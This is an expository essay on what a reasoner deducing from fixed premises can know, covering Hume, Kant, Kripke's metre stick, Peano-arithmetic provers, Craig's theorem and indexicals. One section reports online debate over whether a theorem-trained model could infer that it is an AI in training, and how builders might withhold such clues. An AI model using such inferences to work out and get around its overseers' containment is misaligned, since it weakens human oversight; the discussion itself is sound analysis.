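# What a system that only deduces from fixed premises can know about the world

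## A priori knowledge, contingent facts and what deduction does

Deduction is inference in which the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Mathematicians use it to prove theorems, and everyone uses it to draw consequences from what they already accept. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long asked how much a reasoner can learn about the world by deduction alone, without making new observations. The answer depends mostly on the reasoner's premises, and much of the dispute among philosophers is about what anyone can know before observing anything.

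Suppose a machine sits in a sealed room with no window, microphone or network connection. Its memory holds the rules of logic and a list of sentences, and it can write down anything that follows from the list. Somebody asks it whether it is raining outside. If the list contains only the axioms of arithmetic, the machine can prove theorems about numbers forever without reaching an answer. If the list instead contains "It rains here all day every Tuesday" and "Today is Tuesday", the machine can answer yes in a step or two. That answer is only as reliable as those two sentences, which someone outside the room had to get by watching the sky and checking a calendar.

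The list contains the machine's fixed premises, the statements it starts from and cannot add to by observing. For a machine, an observation is any input that depends on how the world happens to be and was not on the list, such as a camera image or a question typed at a keyboard.

### Justification and truth

Logicians call an argument valid when no possible situation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. In *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995), a student reads on the notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. Bright says he will not, so the student concludes that Dullard will. The argument is valid, and it would stay valid if the notice board were wrong, because validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion.

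A person knows something a priori if her reason for believing it does not rest on experience, and a posteriori if it does. In the standard examples, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori*, we know a priori that all bachelors are unmarried and a posteriori that it is raining outside now. *Debating the A Priori* (Boghossian and Williamson, 2020) has a similar pair, in which we have to open our eyes to know that it is sunny, but not to know that if it is sunny then it is sunny. Most philosophers count memory and introspection as experience, along with the five senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* adds the testimony of other people. They exclude experience that a person needed only to understand the sentence. A person must have seen colours to understand "nothing is red all over and green all over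 at once", but the colours she has seen are not her evidence for it.

A possible world is a way things could have been. A proposition is necessary if it is true in every possible world, and contingent if it is true in some and false in others. For example, it is necessary that seven plus five equals twelve, but contingent that it is raining in Glasgow at noon on a particular day, since the sky could have been clear.

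"A priori" and "a posteriori" describe a person's grounds for a belief, while "necessary" and "contingent" describe the truth itself, whether or not anyone believes it. Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) gives an example of a necessary truth known a posteriori. A computer reports that a certain number is prime, and nobody has done the calculation by hand. If the number is prime, it is necessarily prime. But people who read the report believe it because of what they know about physics and how the machine was built, which is a posteriori evidence. Someone else could do the arithmetic and know the same truth a priori.

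Before Kripke, many philosophers expected the distinction between a priori and a posteriori truths to match the one between necessary and contingent truths. According to Weatherson (2016), in *Analytic-Synthetic and A Priori-A Posteriori*, most scholars read Kant as holding that all necessary truths, and only those, are knowable a priori. The usual counterexample is that water contains oxygen. On the view that Kripke made popular, this truth is necessary because nothing without oxygen could have been water, but chemists had to discover it. Some philosophers still reject that reading of the case. If that reading is right, the sealed machine with only the axioms of arithmetic cannot deduce some necessary truths, just as it cannot deduce any facts about the weather.

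### Hume's division and Kant's addition

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), divided the objects of human inquiry into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas include geometry, algebra and arithmetic. Thought alone can discover them, and Euclid's theorems would hold even if nature contained no circle or triangle. Everything else is a matter of fact, and its opposite is always possible. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow, but there is no contradiction in supposing that it won't. Demonstrating a statement means showing that its denial is contradictory, so no one can demonstrate a matter of fact. Hume imagined Adam on his first day, with perfect powers of reasoning, looking at water. Adam could not have inferred from its fluidity and transparency that it could drown him. The weakness in Hume's argument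 is his test for possibility. He took whatever we can distinctly conceive to be possible, but people could conceive of water without oxygen, even though water cannot lack it. That example counts against the test more than against Hume's conclusion, because Adam could not have worked out the composition of water by thinking either.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant accepted that we learn from experience how things are, but never that they must be so. He concluded that if we think of a judgment as necessary, or as having no possible exception, we have it a priori. He also distinguished analytic judgments, in which the subject already contains the predicate ("all bodies are extended"), from synthetic judgments, which add something to the subject ("all bodies are heavy"). Kant claimed that some synthetic judgments are a priori, so that reason supplies substantive truths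 as well as analysing concepts. One of his examples was the principle that every alteration has a cause. Another was 7 + 5 = 12, because he held that the idea of adding the two numbers does not yet contain the number twelve, and that one has to count up to it, for instance on one's fingers.

Both examples have since met objections. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century, building on work by Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, treated arithmetic as logic plus definitions, which would make it analytic in a wider sense than Kant's. Many physicists believe that some subatomic events are genuinely random, and if they are right, the causal principle is false. Casullo, in the encyclopedia entry *Knowledge, A Priori*, also finds a gap in the argument from necessity. Even if we cannot learn from experience that 7 + 5 *must* be 12, we may still learn from it that 7 + 5 *is* 12, and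 Kant needed to rule that out as well.

The outcome of this dispute makes less difference to the machine in the room than one might expect. If Kant's causal principle is true and a priori, and we add it to the machine's list, the machine can conclude that if the weather has changed, something caused the change, but it still cannot deduce whether the weather has changed.

### Why a contingent conclusion needs a contingent premise

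A short argument explains the failure without relying on Hume's or Kant's psychology. Let the premises be A1 to An and the conclusion be C.

1. Suppose every premise is necessary. Then all of them are true in every possible world.
2. Suppose the inference is valid. Then no possible world makes all the premises true and C false.
3. Pick any possible world. By step 1 the premises are all true there, so by step 2 C is true there.
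4. Since the choice of world made no difference, C is true in every possible world. C is necessary.

Necessary premises entail only necessary conclusions, so a valid argument for a contingent conclusion must have at least one premise that is not necessary. If all the premises are true, that premise is contingent. Without this condition, it could be necessarily false. In ordinary logic, for example, "0 = 1" and the axioms of arithmetic together entail every statement, including "it is raining". Someone who inferred that it was raining from those premises would not know it, even if it was.

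Kant similarly wrote that we can use the principle of contradiction to derive a synthetic truth only if we presuppose another synthetic truth from which it follows.

The four steps concern only truth and do not mention observation. To conclude that nobody can know a contingent fact without observing, we must add that everything we know a priori is necessary. Casullo attributes this thesis to Kant, and Kripke denied it, citing cases such as the length of the standard metre bar in Paris. A critic can do little against the argument about necessary premises, because it is a matter of logic, but the further claim that a reasoner who has observed nothing has only necessary premises is philosophical, and people do contest it.

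### Axioms only, or any frozen stock

"Fixed premises" can mean two things, and much confusion about what pure reasoning can do comes from switching between them. In the narrow sense, the premises are only axioms of logic and mathematics. In the wide sense, they can be any statements, including empirical ones, as long as none are added once the reasoning has begun.

Kant illustrated a loose use of "a priori" with the example of a man who undermines the foundations of his house. People would say the man might have known a priori that the house would fall, meaning that he didn't need to wait and see. But he could not have known it wholly a priori, because he first had to learn from experience that bodies are heavy and fall when unsupported. His premises were fixed by the time he dug, but they relied on earlier observations.

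On the narrow reading, the machine in the sealed room can derive no contingent truths, assuming that its axioms are necessary and its rules valid. On the wide reading, it can derive a great many, and some may surprise the people who wrote its premises. In Hume's example from mechanics, we learn from experience that the force of a moving body depends on both its mass and its velocity. We can then use geometry to work out the right dimensions for the parts of a machine that lets a small force lift a great weight. The design may be new to everyone, but the law came from observation, and Hume insisted that no amount of abstract reasoning would have brought us any closer to it. The whole argument is usually called a posteriori because it has at least one empirical premise, even if its other premises are a priori.

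Even on the wide reading, the machine cannot decide any statement that could be true or false without contradicting the list, however long it runs. A list compiled on Monday may contain every rainfall record ever made and still not settle whether it will rain on Tuesday. To answer a question about the weather now, the machine also needs a premise giving the current time, and that premise goes out of date faster than almost any other on the list.

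Whenever the machine with empirical premises can derive C from A1 to An, a machine with only the rules of logic can derive the conditional "if A1 and … and An, then C". This conditional is necessary, and proving it requires no observation. For example, the machine with only the rules of logic can prove that if it rains here all day every Tuesday and today is Tuesday, then it is raining here. It cannot prove that it is raining, because it cannot establish that those two conditions hold.

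### How doubt passes through a proof

Empirical premises are rarely certain, and a machine that cannot observe cannot check them. How much doubt reaches the conclusion? Call the uncertainty of a statement, written u, the chance that it is false. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits to Patrick Suppes, is that for any valid argument

u(C) ≤ u(A1) + u(A2) + … + u(An).

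The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false. Edgington illustrates this with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. Similarly, if two statements have probabilities of 90% and 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 70%, and whatever follows from them is at least that probable.

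If two premises are each 99% probable, a conclusion deduced from them is at least 98% probable. With twenty such premises the guaranteed minimum falls to 80%, and with a hundred it falls to zero. Adams and Levine report in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975) that these bounds are the best possible. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion as doubtful as the sum of the premises' uncertainties allows. The lottery paradox is the extreme case. Each ticket in a million will very probably lose, but the million statements that each ticket will lose together imply that no ticket will win, which is false.

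The 80% is a lower bound, and the true figure may well be higher. The probability that all twenty premises are true is about 82% if their errors are independent, and 99% if the errors always occur together. But independence is itself a claim about the world, and Adams and Levine class it as an inductive assumption, which deduction cannot supply.

Redundancy helps more. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. The answers entail that exactly 629 are Democrats, but one wrong answer can make that conclusion false. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the sum rule guarantees nothing. "At least 600 are Democrats" is far safer, because it is false only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. A refined version of the rule divides the weight of each of those answers by 30, so the chance of error is at most 629 × 0.01 /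 30, or about 21%, without assuming that errors are independent.

All of this assumes that the proof is valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person adding up figures for a tax return has a priori grounds for the total, but would still be right to give it up if a calculator showed a different one. Mistakes in reasoning are a separate source of doubt from the premises, and can affect even a proof whose premises are all axioms.

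### Inferences that go beyond the premises

People often use "deduction" for other kinds of inference, such as induction, which goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, someone who has seen a thousand white swans may infer that all swans are white. The premise can be true and the conclusion false, because the next swan may be black. Hume looked for a justification for this step and found none. Logic alone can't show that the future will resemble the past, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. An argument from past success would assume the resemblance it was meant to prove.

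Inference to the best explanation goes from evidence to the hypothesis that would best account for it. In an example of Hume's, a man who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people were once there. Hume discussed this simply as reasoning from effect to cause. The inference is good but not deductively valid, because the watch might have washed ashore in a crate.

Suppose the list in the sealed room contains the sentence "The umbrella in the hall is dripping" instead of the Tuesday rule and the date. The machine can't deduce anything about the weather from this. It could infer with fair confidence that it is raining, because rain is the best explanation, but it would be wrong if someone had just rinsed the umbrella under a tap. One can always make such an argument valid by adding a premise, such as that umbrellas in this hall drip only when it is raining. The doubt about the inference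 then becomes doubt about the new premise, which is contingent and which somebody would have had to learn by watching umbrellas.

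## A theorem prover that has only the axioms of arithmetic

Suppose the machine in the sealed room has premises of the narrow kind, and that its list holds only the Peano axioms. These are the standard axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In words:

- Zero is a number, and every number has a successor, which is the next number.
- Zero is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.
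- Adding zero to n gives n. Adding the successor of m to n gives the successor of n + m.
- Multiplying n by zero gives zero. Multiplying n by the successor of m gives n × m plus n.
- If zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it.

The last item, induction, stands for an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that the machine can express using zero, successor, addition, multiplication and logical symbols. The machine does not have to store them all, because a short program can check whether a sentence is one of them.

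To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, the machine uses the rule for addition. Since 2 is the successor of 1, 2 + 2 is the successor of 2 + 1. Likewise, 2 + 1 is the successor of 2 + 0, which is 2. So 2 + 2 is two places after 2, which is 4. The machine can get from 7 + 5 to 12 by the same method, much as Kant's reader does by counting on fingers.

If the axioms of arithmetic are necessary truths, a prover that has only those axioms cannot prove any contingent fact, including any about the physical world. Some philosophers would deny that the axioms are necessary, because they think that numbers do not exist or might not have existed. The argument from necessity also leaves open whether the prover could prove necessary truths about physical things, such as that water contains oxygen. An argument about vocabulary addresses both problems.

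### Reinterpreting the word "apple"

If we add the word "apple" to the machine's vocabulary without adding any axioms, the machine can prove neither "There is an apple" nor "There are no apples". Its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, whatever "apple" means. Suppose we leave the arithmetical words as they are but let "apple" mean what "unicorn" means now. The axioms are still true, because none of them contains the word, but "There is an apple" is false, so the machine cannot prove it. If we let "apple" mean "even number" instead, the axioms are still true but "There are no apples" is false, so the machine cannot prove that either.

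If the machine can prove a sentence containing "apple", it can prove the same sentence with "unicorn" in place of "apple", because we can replace the word in every line of the proof. So it cannot prove anything that distinguishes apples from unicorns. It can still prove sentences such as "Every apple is an apple" and "Either 2 + 2 = 4 or all apples are red". The second is true because 2 + 2 = 4, whatever color apples are.

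The argument also applies to some truths that are not contingent. People know a priori that all bachelors are unmarried, but the prover cannot prove it because no axiom connects "bachelor" with "unmarried". For the same reason, it cannot prove that water contains oxygen.

The machine can prove that two apples and two more make four only as a conditional: if exactly two apples are in the bowl, exactly two are on the table, and none is in both places, then exactly four are in the bowl or on the table. The proof does not require the Peano axioms, because the logic of "and", "not" and "is identical to" is enough. The conditional would be true even if apples did not exist.

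We have to observe a physical process to find out whether it behaves like addition. A litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes less than two litres. Many computers contain counters that go up to 255 and then return to 0, so in these counters zero comes after another number. The sealed machine may contain such a counter while it proves theorems from the axiom that zero is not the successor of any number. There is no contradiction, because the axiom is about numbers, not the counter.

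Some people feel that this makes arithmetic sound too much like a game with made-up rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the web forum LessWrong, discusses this feeling in *Logical Pinpointing*. Checking whether "2 + 2 = 4" follows from the Peano axioms seems quite different from comparing a belief with our universe. But people working with numbers do not feel that they are inventing assumptions and drawing consequences from them. The numbers seem to exist already, and the axioms seem to be a way of talking about them. If that impression is right, the machine's theorems describe something real, as "the sky is blue" does, though they still do not describe physical objects such as apples.

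### Craig's theorem and the number of things

The vocabulary argument has an exact version, which also reveals an exception. It uses a theorem that William Craig proved in the 1950s about first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "not" and "is identical to". Wolter's *Theory and Applications of Craig Interpolants* (2023) defines an interpolant of two sentences φ and ψ as a sentence χ that uses only their shared vocabulary (the non-logical words that occur in both) and satisfies φ ⊨ χ ⊨ ψ, where "⊨" means "entails". Craig proved that whenever φ entails ψ, there is an interpolant.

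For example, "Anna is a logician, and every logician owns a cat" entails "Anna owns a cat or a dog". The interpolant is "Anna owns a cat". It leaves out logicians, who appear only in the premise, and dogs, which appear only in the conclusion.

Now suppose that the machine has proved some sentence ψ that contains "apple" and perhaps "red", but no arithmetical words.

1. The proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms. Join them with "and" to make one sentence, φ.
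2. φ and ψ have no non-logical words in common, so their interpolant χ contains only words of logic.
3. A sentence containing only words of logic can do no more than put conditions on how many things there are. For example, "There are an x, a y and a z, and no two of them are identical" means that there are at least three things.
4. Since χ entails ψ, all that the axioms contribute to the conclusion about apples is a condition on the number of things.

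The axioms constrain that number because they require infinitely many objects. If 5 were the same number as 3, then 4 would be the same as 2, since different numbers have different successors. By the same reasoning, 3 would be the same as 1, and 2 the same as 0. Zero would then be the successor of 1, which the axioms rule out. The same argument applies to any two numbers in the series, so the machine can prove that there are at least a million things, or at least any other finite number.

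Every sentence about apples that the machine can prove therefore follows from "There are at least n things", for some number n. For example, the machine can prove "If there are fewer than ten apples, then at least a million things are not apples." This is not a truth of logic, but it follows from the existence of 1,000,009 things. It is true only because we counted the numbers themselves as things, though it looks like a discovery about the contents of the universe.

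To remove the exception, we restrict what "all" and "some" cover. In the axioms, they cover only numbers, so "everything" becomes "every number". An unrestricted conclusion would still cover numbers as well as physical things, so in any conclusion about the physical world, we restrict "all" and "some" to physical things. If logic alone does not guarantee such a conclusion, it is false for some possible collection of physical things, perhaps an empty one. In a world made up of that collection and the numbers, the axioms are true, because they concern only the numbers, but the conclusion is false. The axioms therefore do not entail any such conclusion, so the machine cannot prove even that there is at least one physical thing.

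If we add the definition "An apple is an even number" to the axioms, the machine can prove a great deal about "apples", but only because the word now means something else. The logician Evert Beth proved that if a set of first-order axioms fixes what a word applies to, once we have settled what the other words apply to, then the axioms entail an explicit definition of that word in terms of the others. The Peano axioms leave what "apple" applies to completely open. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, surveys the use of Craig's and Beth's theorems in philosophy and finds scattered uses but no coherent research programme.

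### What the machine can prove about its own program

The theorem prover is a program running on a computer. Its language has no term for computers, but it can prove many things about programs because programs can be encoded as numbers.

Suppose a toy program writes rows of digits, starting with the row 1. At each step it adds one digit to the end, a 2 if the last digit is 1 and a 1 if the last digit is 2. If we read each row as an ordinary number, adding the digit d to the end of the row s gives 10 × s + d, and the last digit of s is its remainder on division by ten. The program then becomes a rule of arithmetic in which the next number is 10 × s + 2 if s leaves remainder 1, and 10 × s + 1 otherwise.

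- At the start the number is 1, which leaves remainder 1.
- After one step it is 10 × 1 + 2 = 12, which leaves remainder 2.
- After two steps it is 10 × 12 + 1 = 121, which leaves remainder 1.
- After three steps it is 10 × 121 + 2 = 1212.

The machine can calculate each line from its axioms, so it can prove that the program's output after three steps is 1212. By induction, it can also prove that the last digit is 1 after any even number of steps, including 10¹⁰⁰, which no physical computer will ever reach.

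The same method works for longer alphabets. *Encoding arithmetic in arithmetic*, a set of notes from Trinity College Dublin, gives each symbol of a formal language its own digit, so that any text in the language becomes one large number. Arithmetic can also express the relation between a number and its encoding, because computing one from the other is straightforward. To describe a whole run of a program, we also need to pack a sequence of numbers into a single number. *The Characterization of Computation via Predicates And Some Consequences* (Maia, 2023) starts with this step, then uses it to handle recursion, in which each result depends on the one before. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) goes through a proof that Peano arithmetic can represent every computable function, which means that if a program outputs b for input a, this fact can be proved from the Peano axioms.

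This also covers the machine's own program, which works on rows of symbols like the toy program, but with longer rows and more complicated rules. If p is the number that encodes the machine's program, the machine can prove a statement such as "After n steps, program p has printed '2 + 2 = 4'". If it proves this by going through the steps one at a time, the proof takes more than n steps, so the machine will already have printed "2 + 2 = 4" by the time it finishes.

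But the machine cannot prove that it has printed anything. The theorem is about what follows from the rules encoded in p, and it would be true even if nobody had ever built a computer or the power had failed at the second step. The vocabulary argument applies to "computer", "electricity" and "running" just as it does to "apple", so the machine cannot prove that any physical object runs program p.

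The prover can prove theorems about program p, but it cannot prove that p is its own program. It can prove similar theorems about any other program. Another machine could have the same axioms but run a different program, and both machines could prove the same theorems. Since only one of them runs p, none of those theorems can establish that the machine proving it runs p. A programmer could add the sentence "This machine runs program p" to the axioms, but that would be an empirical premise, as would a log of what the machine has printed.

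The theorem prover can prove results about programs that simulate physical worlds. For example, it can prove that a simulated world with certain laws and a certain starting state will contain a pattern shaped like an apple after n steps. It can prove other results about worlds with different laws, but it can't prove which of these worlds, if any, resembles the real one.

The prover can follow any program for any finite number of steps, but it also cannot prove for every program whether it eventually stops. If it could, and its theorems about stopping were all true, we could find out whether any program stops by searching through the prover's proofs until we found the answer. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such general method exists. Oberhoff argues that results of this kind, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems, belong primarily to the study of computation rather than arithmetic.

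Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that if the axioms are consistent, the machine cannot prove that they are. Consistency means that no contradiction follows from the axioms, so a program that lists all their consequences never prints "0 = 1". If the axioms are consistent, the machine can prove for each n that "0 = 1" is not among the first n lines, but it cannot prove that "0 = 1" never appears. Gödel's argument uses a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof from these axioms". If the axioms are consistent, G has no proof, and the machine can prove this conditional. If it could also prove that the axioms are consistent, it could combine the two and prove G, which is impossible if they really are consistent. Observing the world would not supply the missing proof, because consistency is a mathematical matter. Watching the machine print billions of lines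 without a contradiction would provide some inductive evidence of consistency.

### Whether a list of theorems reveals its makers

So far, the prover has had no problems to solve. In practice, people give it some, and commenters on LessWrong have disagreed about what a very capable prover could learn from those problems.

One commenter argued that a system that thinks only about mathematics need not know that there is a real world, because it could not deduce this from first principles. A second commenter agreed that pure mathematics would give too few clues, and thought that people could keep the training data clean enough to avoid revealing anything. The first replied that the system could train without any data, like MuZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself, and doubted that it could derive the physical world from the Peano axioms. The second answered that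 the data would be mathematical, but that if it also included computer code, people would have to remove details such as variable names, which could contain clues about the physical universe.

The opposite view comes from a separate thread about a written debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. Yudkowsky had remarked that science involves inferring the causes of sensory experience, and that the same problem arises in how humans do mathematics. A reader spelled out what this might mean. If people trained a model on theorems until it was superintelligent, the selection of theorems would contain many hints about the process that had selected them. From these the model might infer that it was an AI in training on Earth.

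Yudkowsky said the answer would depend on how superintelligent the model was and how it was built. He would not be surprised if somebody got theorem-proving far beyond human ability from a mind that did not generalise beyond theorems. He assumed that the theorems would be traditional mathematics, not real-world computations expressed as theorems, such as what GPT-4 would say about some subject. GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI trained on a vast amount of human writing.

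The GPT-4 example shows how facts about the world can get into a problem in arithmetic. A language model is a program with a very large set of numbers, its trained weights. "This program, with these weights, gives this output for this input" is a statement about a computation, and if it is true, the Peano axioms entail it. But the weights in the statement depend on what people have written, so nobody could have known without observation that these were the weights to ask about.

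The axioms of arithmetic entail a theorem T, but they do not entail "Someone has asked for a proof of T". Suppose two laboratories give identical provers the same axioms but different lists of problems. The same theorems follow from the axioms in both laboratories, so if a prover can tell which one it is in, it must be using its list. The list depends on how the world is and was not among the axioms, so it is an observation. The fact that somebody chose to give the prover these axioms rather than, for instance, Euclid's is also an observation, because the axioms do not entail it.

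This settles what kind of knowledge the reader had in mind, but doesn't show that the model would fail to get it. Picking one problem out of 1,024 conveys up to ten bits of information, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, so a list of a hundred such problems can convey up to a thousand bits. Suppose that many of the problems concern the sums of numbers' decimal digits. Base ten has no special mathematical status, so the list suggests that its makers count in tens. If makers who count in tens are a hundred times as likely to set such problems as makers who don't, the list multiplies the odds that they count in tens by a hundred.

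To draw that conclusion from the list, the prover also needs the hypothesis that the problems have makers, some idea of how likely different makers are, and some idea of which problems each would choose. None of this follows from the Peano axioms. The conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, like the one from Hume's watch, and it would be wrong if a random process had produced the list.

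A defender of the reader's view could answer that a reasoner might get its hypotheses from mathematics, without any support from experience. It could consider every program that would print the list, including programs that simulate whole worlds with mathematicians in them, and treat shorter programs as more probable. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction like this in the 1960s. No real computer could carry it out in full, though a powerful reasoner might approximate it. But the preference for shorter programs is an inductive assumption, not an axiom of arithmetic, and the reasoner still needs the list to tell which programs to rule out. Yudkowsky's bolder claim about what a superintelligence could learn from a few webcam frames of a falling apple also starts from an observation.

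The two sides are therefore talking about different systems. The commenter who asked about the Peano axioms is right about a machine that has only those axioms, and the reader who imagined the curious model is right that a list of problems can contain evidence about the people who chose it. How much a model could infer from traditional mathematics is an empirical question, and neither thread reports an experiment on it.

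The makers could reduce the evidence about themselves by having the machine work through all possible statements in order of length. Many different makers might choose that rule, so it would reveal little about which of them built the machine. They would also have to keep the machine's source code out of its data, because a programmer's comments and variable names can reveal as much as a list of problems.

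## The metre stick, the inventor of the zip and "I am here now"

The theorem prover cannot derive contingent facts, because every axiom it starts from is necessary. A reasoner who knew even one contingent truth a priori could use it as a premise and escape that limit. Kripke thought that such knowledge was possible, and in *Naming and Necessity* he explains why many philosophers thought it was not. A truth that depends on some contingent feature of our world could have been false, so it seemed that nobody could know it without looking. Kripke's best-known exception to this reasoning involves a metre stick.

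### Kripke's stick

Someone who wants a unit of length holds up a stick, S, and stipulates that "one metre" is to be the length S has at that moment, t₀. She can then say "S is one metre long at t₀" without measuring anything. According to Kripke, she knows this as a result of her stipulation, and so she knows it a priori.

It is less obvious that the truth is contingent. If someone had heated the stick just before t₀, it would have been longer, and Kripke says it would then not have been one metre long. The stipulation fixes which length "one metre" refers to, but it does not give "one metre" the same meaning as "the length of S at t₀". Kripke calls an expression a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible world. "One metre" is rigid, so it refers to the same length even when we discuss what would have happened if someone had heated the stick. "The length of S at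 t₀" is not rigid, because S could have been longer or shorter. Ludwig Wittgenstein had written that we can say of the standard metre in Paris neither that it is one metre long nor that it is not. Kripke thought he must be wrong, because he saw no reason why a stick 39.37 inches long should not be a metre long.

The definer seems to learn very little about the stick. Kripke conceded in a footnote, quoted in Salmon's *Naming and Non-necessity* (2020), that in at least some sense she plausibly learns no new fact about the world merely by setting up a system of measurement.

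Turri, in *Contingent A Priori Knowledge*, objects that the example treats two truths as one. The first is that if someone defines a unit as the whole length of a stick, the stick measures exactly one unit at that instant. This general truth is a priori, but it is also necessary. The second is the contingent truth that S in particular is one metre long at t₀. To derive it from the first, the definer also has to know that S is the stick she is using, which she knows by seeing it.

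Salmon argues that a definer who can see S knows its length by sight. A defender of Kripke could reply that the definer needs to see S only to have it in mind, much as people need to have seen colours to understand sentences about them. To test this reply, Salmon considers a definer who has heard of S but never seen it, and who wrongly believes that it is about an inch long. After making the same stipulation, she still knows that the sentence "S is one metre long" is true, but she does not know, of the length that is in fact 39.37 inches, that S has it.

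Salmon also reconstructs the reasoning that would take the definer from her words to the stick. In a shortened form, it goes like this:

1. The length of S is the length of S. (Logic)
2. "One metre" refers to the length of S. (Stipulation)
3. So the sentence "The length of S is one metre" is true.
4. That sentence is true if and only if the length of S is one metre.
5. So the length of S is one metre.

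Salmon denies that step 4 is a priori, although it looks trivial. A French speaker who knows no English can learn only from experience that the English sentence "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Even if we grant the definer knowledge of her own language, step 4 connects the sentence with a particular length. If she knew steps 3 and 4 while blindfolded, she would know how long the stick was, but she doesn't.

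Dorr (2011), in *De Re A Priori Knowledge*, takes the opposite view, that people often know contingent truths about particular things a priori. Everyone can know a priori that the spouse of Hillary Clinton is married to her, if any one person is. Dorr argues that we can correctly describe this as knowledge about Bill Clinton, who might never have married her, in some conversations but not others. In a story Dorr takes from Ernest Sosa, a prominent citizen sets fires in disguise, and the police recognise his work without knowing who he is. He can truthfully tell his wife that nobody suspects him, while the police chief truthfully tells reporters that there is someone the detective suspects. If Dorr is right, whether the blindfolded definer knows the length of S may also depend on the conversation. But even in conversations where she counts as knowing it, she could not cut a second stick to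 the same length.

### Julius

The philosopher Gareth Evans used an example that requires no observation. Sainsbury gives the stipulation as "Let us use 'Julius' to refer to whoever invented the zip". Anyone who understands it can know that, if exactly one person invented the zip, Julius did. The condition is needed because a committee might have invented it, and then "Julius" would refer to nobody.

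Like "one metre", "Julius" is rigid. The man who invented the zip might never have thought about fasteners, and somebody else might have invented it. In that case Julius would not have invented the zip, so "Julius invented the zip" is a contingent truth. But a person can know this truth without knowing who invented the zip or in which century, and without being able to recognise the inventor in a photograph.

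Keith Donnellan concluded that in such cases people know that a sentence is true without knowing the truth it expresses. *Superficially and Deeply Contingent A Priori Truths* (Ruffino, 2016) describes one of Donnellan's tests. If someone really knows something about a person, we can report it correctly using any of that person's names. Suppose the inventor's sister, who calls him by another name, overhears the stipulation. She would not say that the philosopher who made it knows that her brother invented the zip.

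Evans accepted that we know the Julius sentence a priori, but he distinguished two kinds of contingency. A truth is superficially contingent if it could have been false. It is deeply contingent if understanding the sentence does not guarantee that some fact makes it true. "It is raining in Glasgow" is contingent in both ways when it is true. The Julius sentence is only superficially contingent, because anyone who understands it can tell that it is true.

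Chalmers's *On the Deeply Contingent A Priori* explains the distinction with two ways of evaluating a sentence at a possible world. To consider a world as counterfactual, we keep our words' actual references and ask whether the sentence would have been true there. To consider it as actual, we suppose that we live in it and let that world determine what our words refer to. If we assume that Whitcomb Judson invented the zip, we can compare our world with one in which Kant did.

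| World | "Julius invented the zip" | "Julius is Judson" |
|---|---|---|
| Ours, where Judson invented the zip | True | True |
| Kant's, considered as counterfactual | False | True |
| Kant's, considered as actual | True | False |

In the middle row, "Julius" still refers to Judson, who did not invent the zip in that world. In the bottom row, we suppose that Kant actually invented the zip, so "Julius" has always referred to Kant.

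A sentence is superficially necessary if it is true in every world considered as counterfactual, and deeply necessary if it is true in every world considered as actual. "If exactly one person invented the zip, Julius invented the zip" is deeply necessary. "Julius is Judson" is superficially necessary, but people had to learn it from history, much as chemists had to discover that water contains oxygen.

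The word "actually" lets us produce superficially contingent truths on any subject. The machine in the sealed room can know a priori that it is raining if and only if it is actually raining, where "actually" means "in our world". This is contingent because its two halves differ in truth value in some worlds. If it is raining in our world, then "it is actually raining" is true in every world, but "it is raining" is false in the dry ones. If it is dry in our world, the two halves differ in the rainy worlds. The machine therefore knows a contingent truth about rain but still can't tell whether it is raining.

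This seems to conflict with the earlier argument that necessary premises entail only necessary conclusions. But that argument assumed that the machine's rules preserve truth in every possible world. A rule that lets the machine write the sentence about rain guarantees only that the sentence is true in whichever world the machine is in. We can repeat the argument for rules of this kind by considering each world as actual. If the premises are deeply necessary, meaning true in every world considered as actual, and the rules preserve that kind of truth, then the conclusion is deeply necessary too.

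Some philosophers reject Evans's approach. Ruffino points out that it relies on the controversial claim that two sentences can have the same content for a thinker even when only one of them could have been false. Winstanley (2011), in *Conceivability, Apriority and Modality*, argues that theories of meaning are the wrong tool for finding out what is necessary, and that genuinely a priori truths are always necessary.

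### "I am here now"

If Anna says "I am here now" in Lisbon at noon on Tuesday, she says something true. Anyone else who said it, anywhere, would also be right. But Anna could have stayed in Porto that day, so it is contingent that she is in Lisbon then.

Ruffino summarises how David Kaplan, who made the example famous, explained it by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. The character of a word is the rule that speakers learn with the language, such as that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. The content is what the word contributes on a particular occasion, so when Anna says "I", the content is Anna. The character of "I am here now" makes it true whenever someone says it, so the speaker can know a priori that it is true. Its content here is that Anna is in Lisbon at noon on Tuesday, which could have been false.

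Anna does not have to know that she is in Lisbon. Kaplan imagined a kidnapped heiress in the boot of a car who does not know the time or where she is. She can still think "It is quiet here now", and her thought is about that place and that time. She can also think "I am here now" and be right, but telling the police this by phone would not help them find her.

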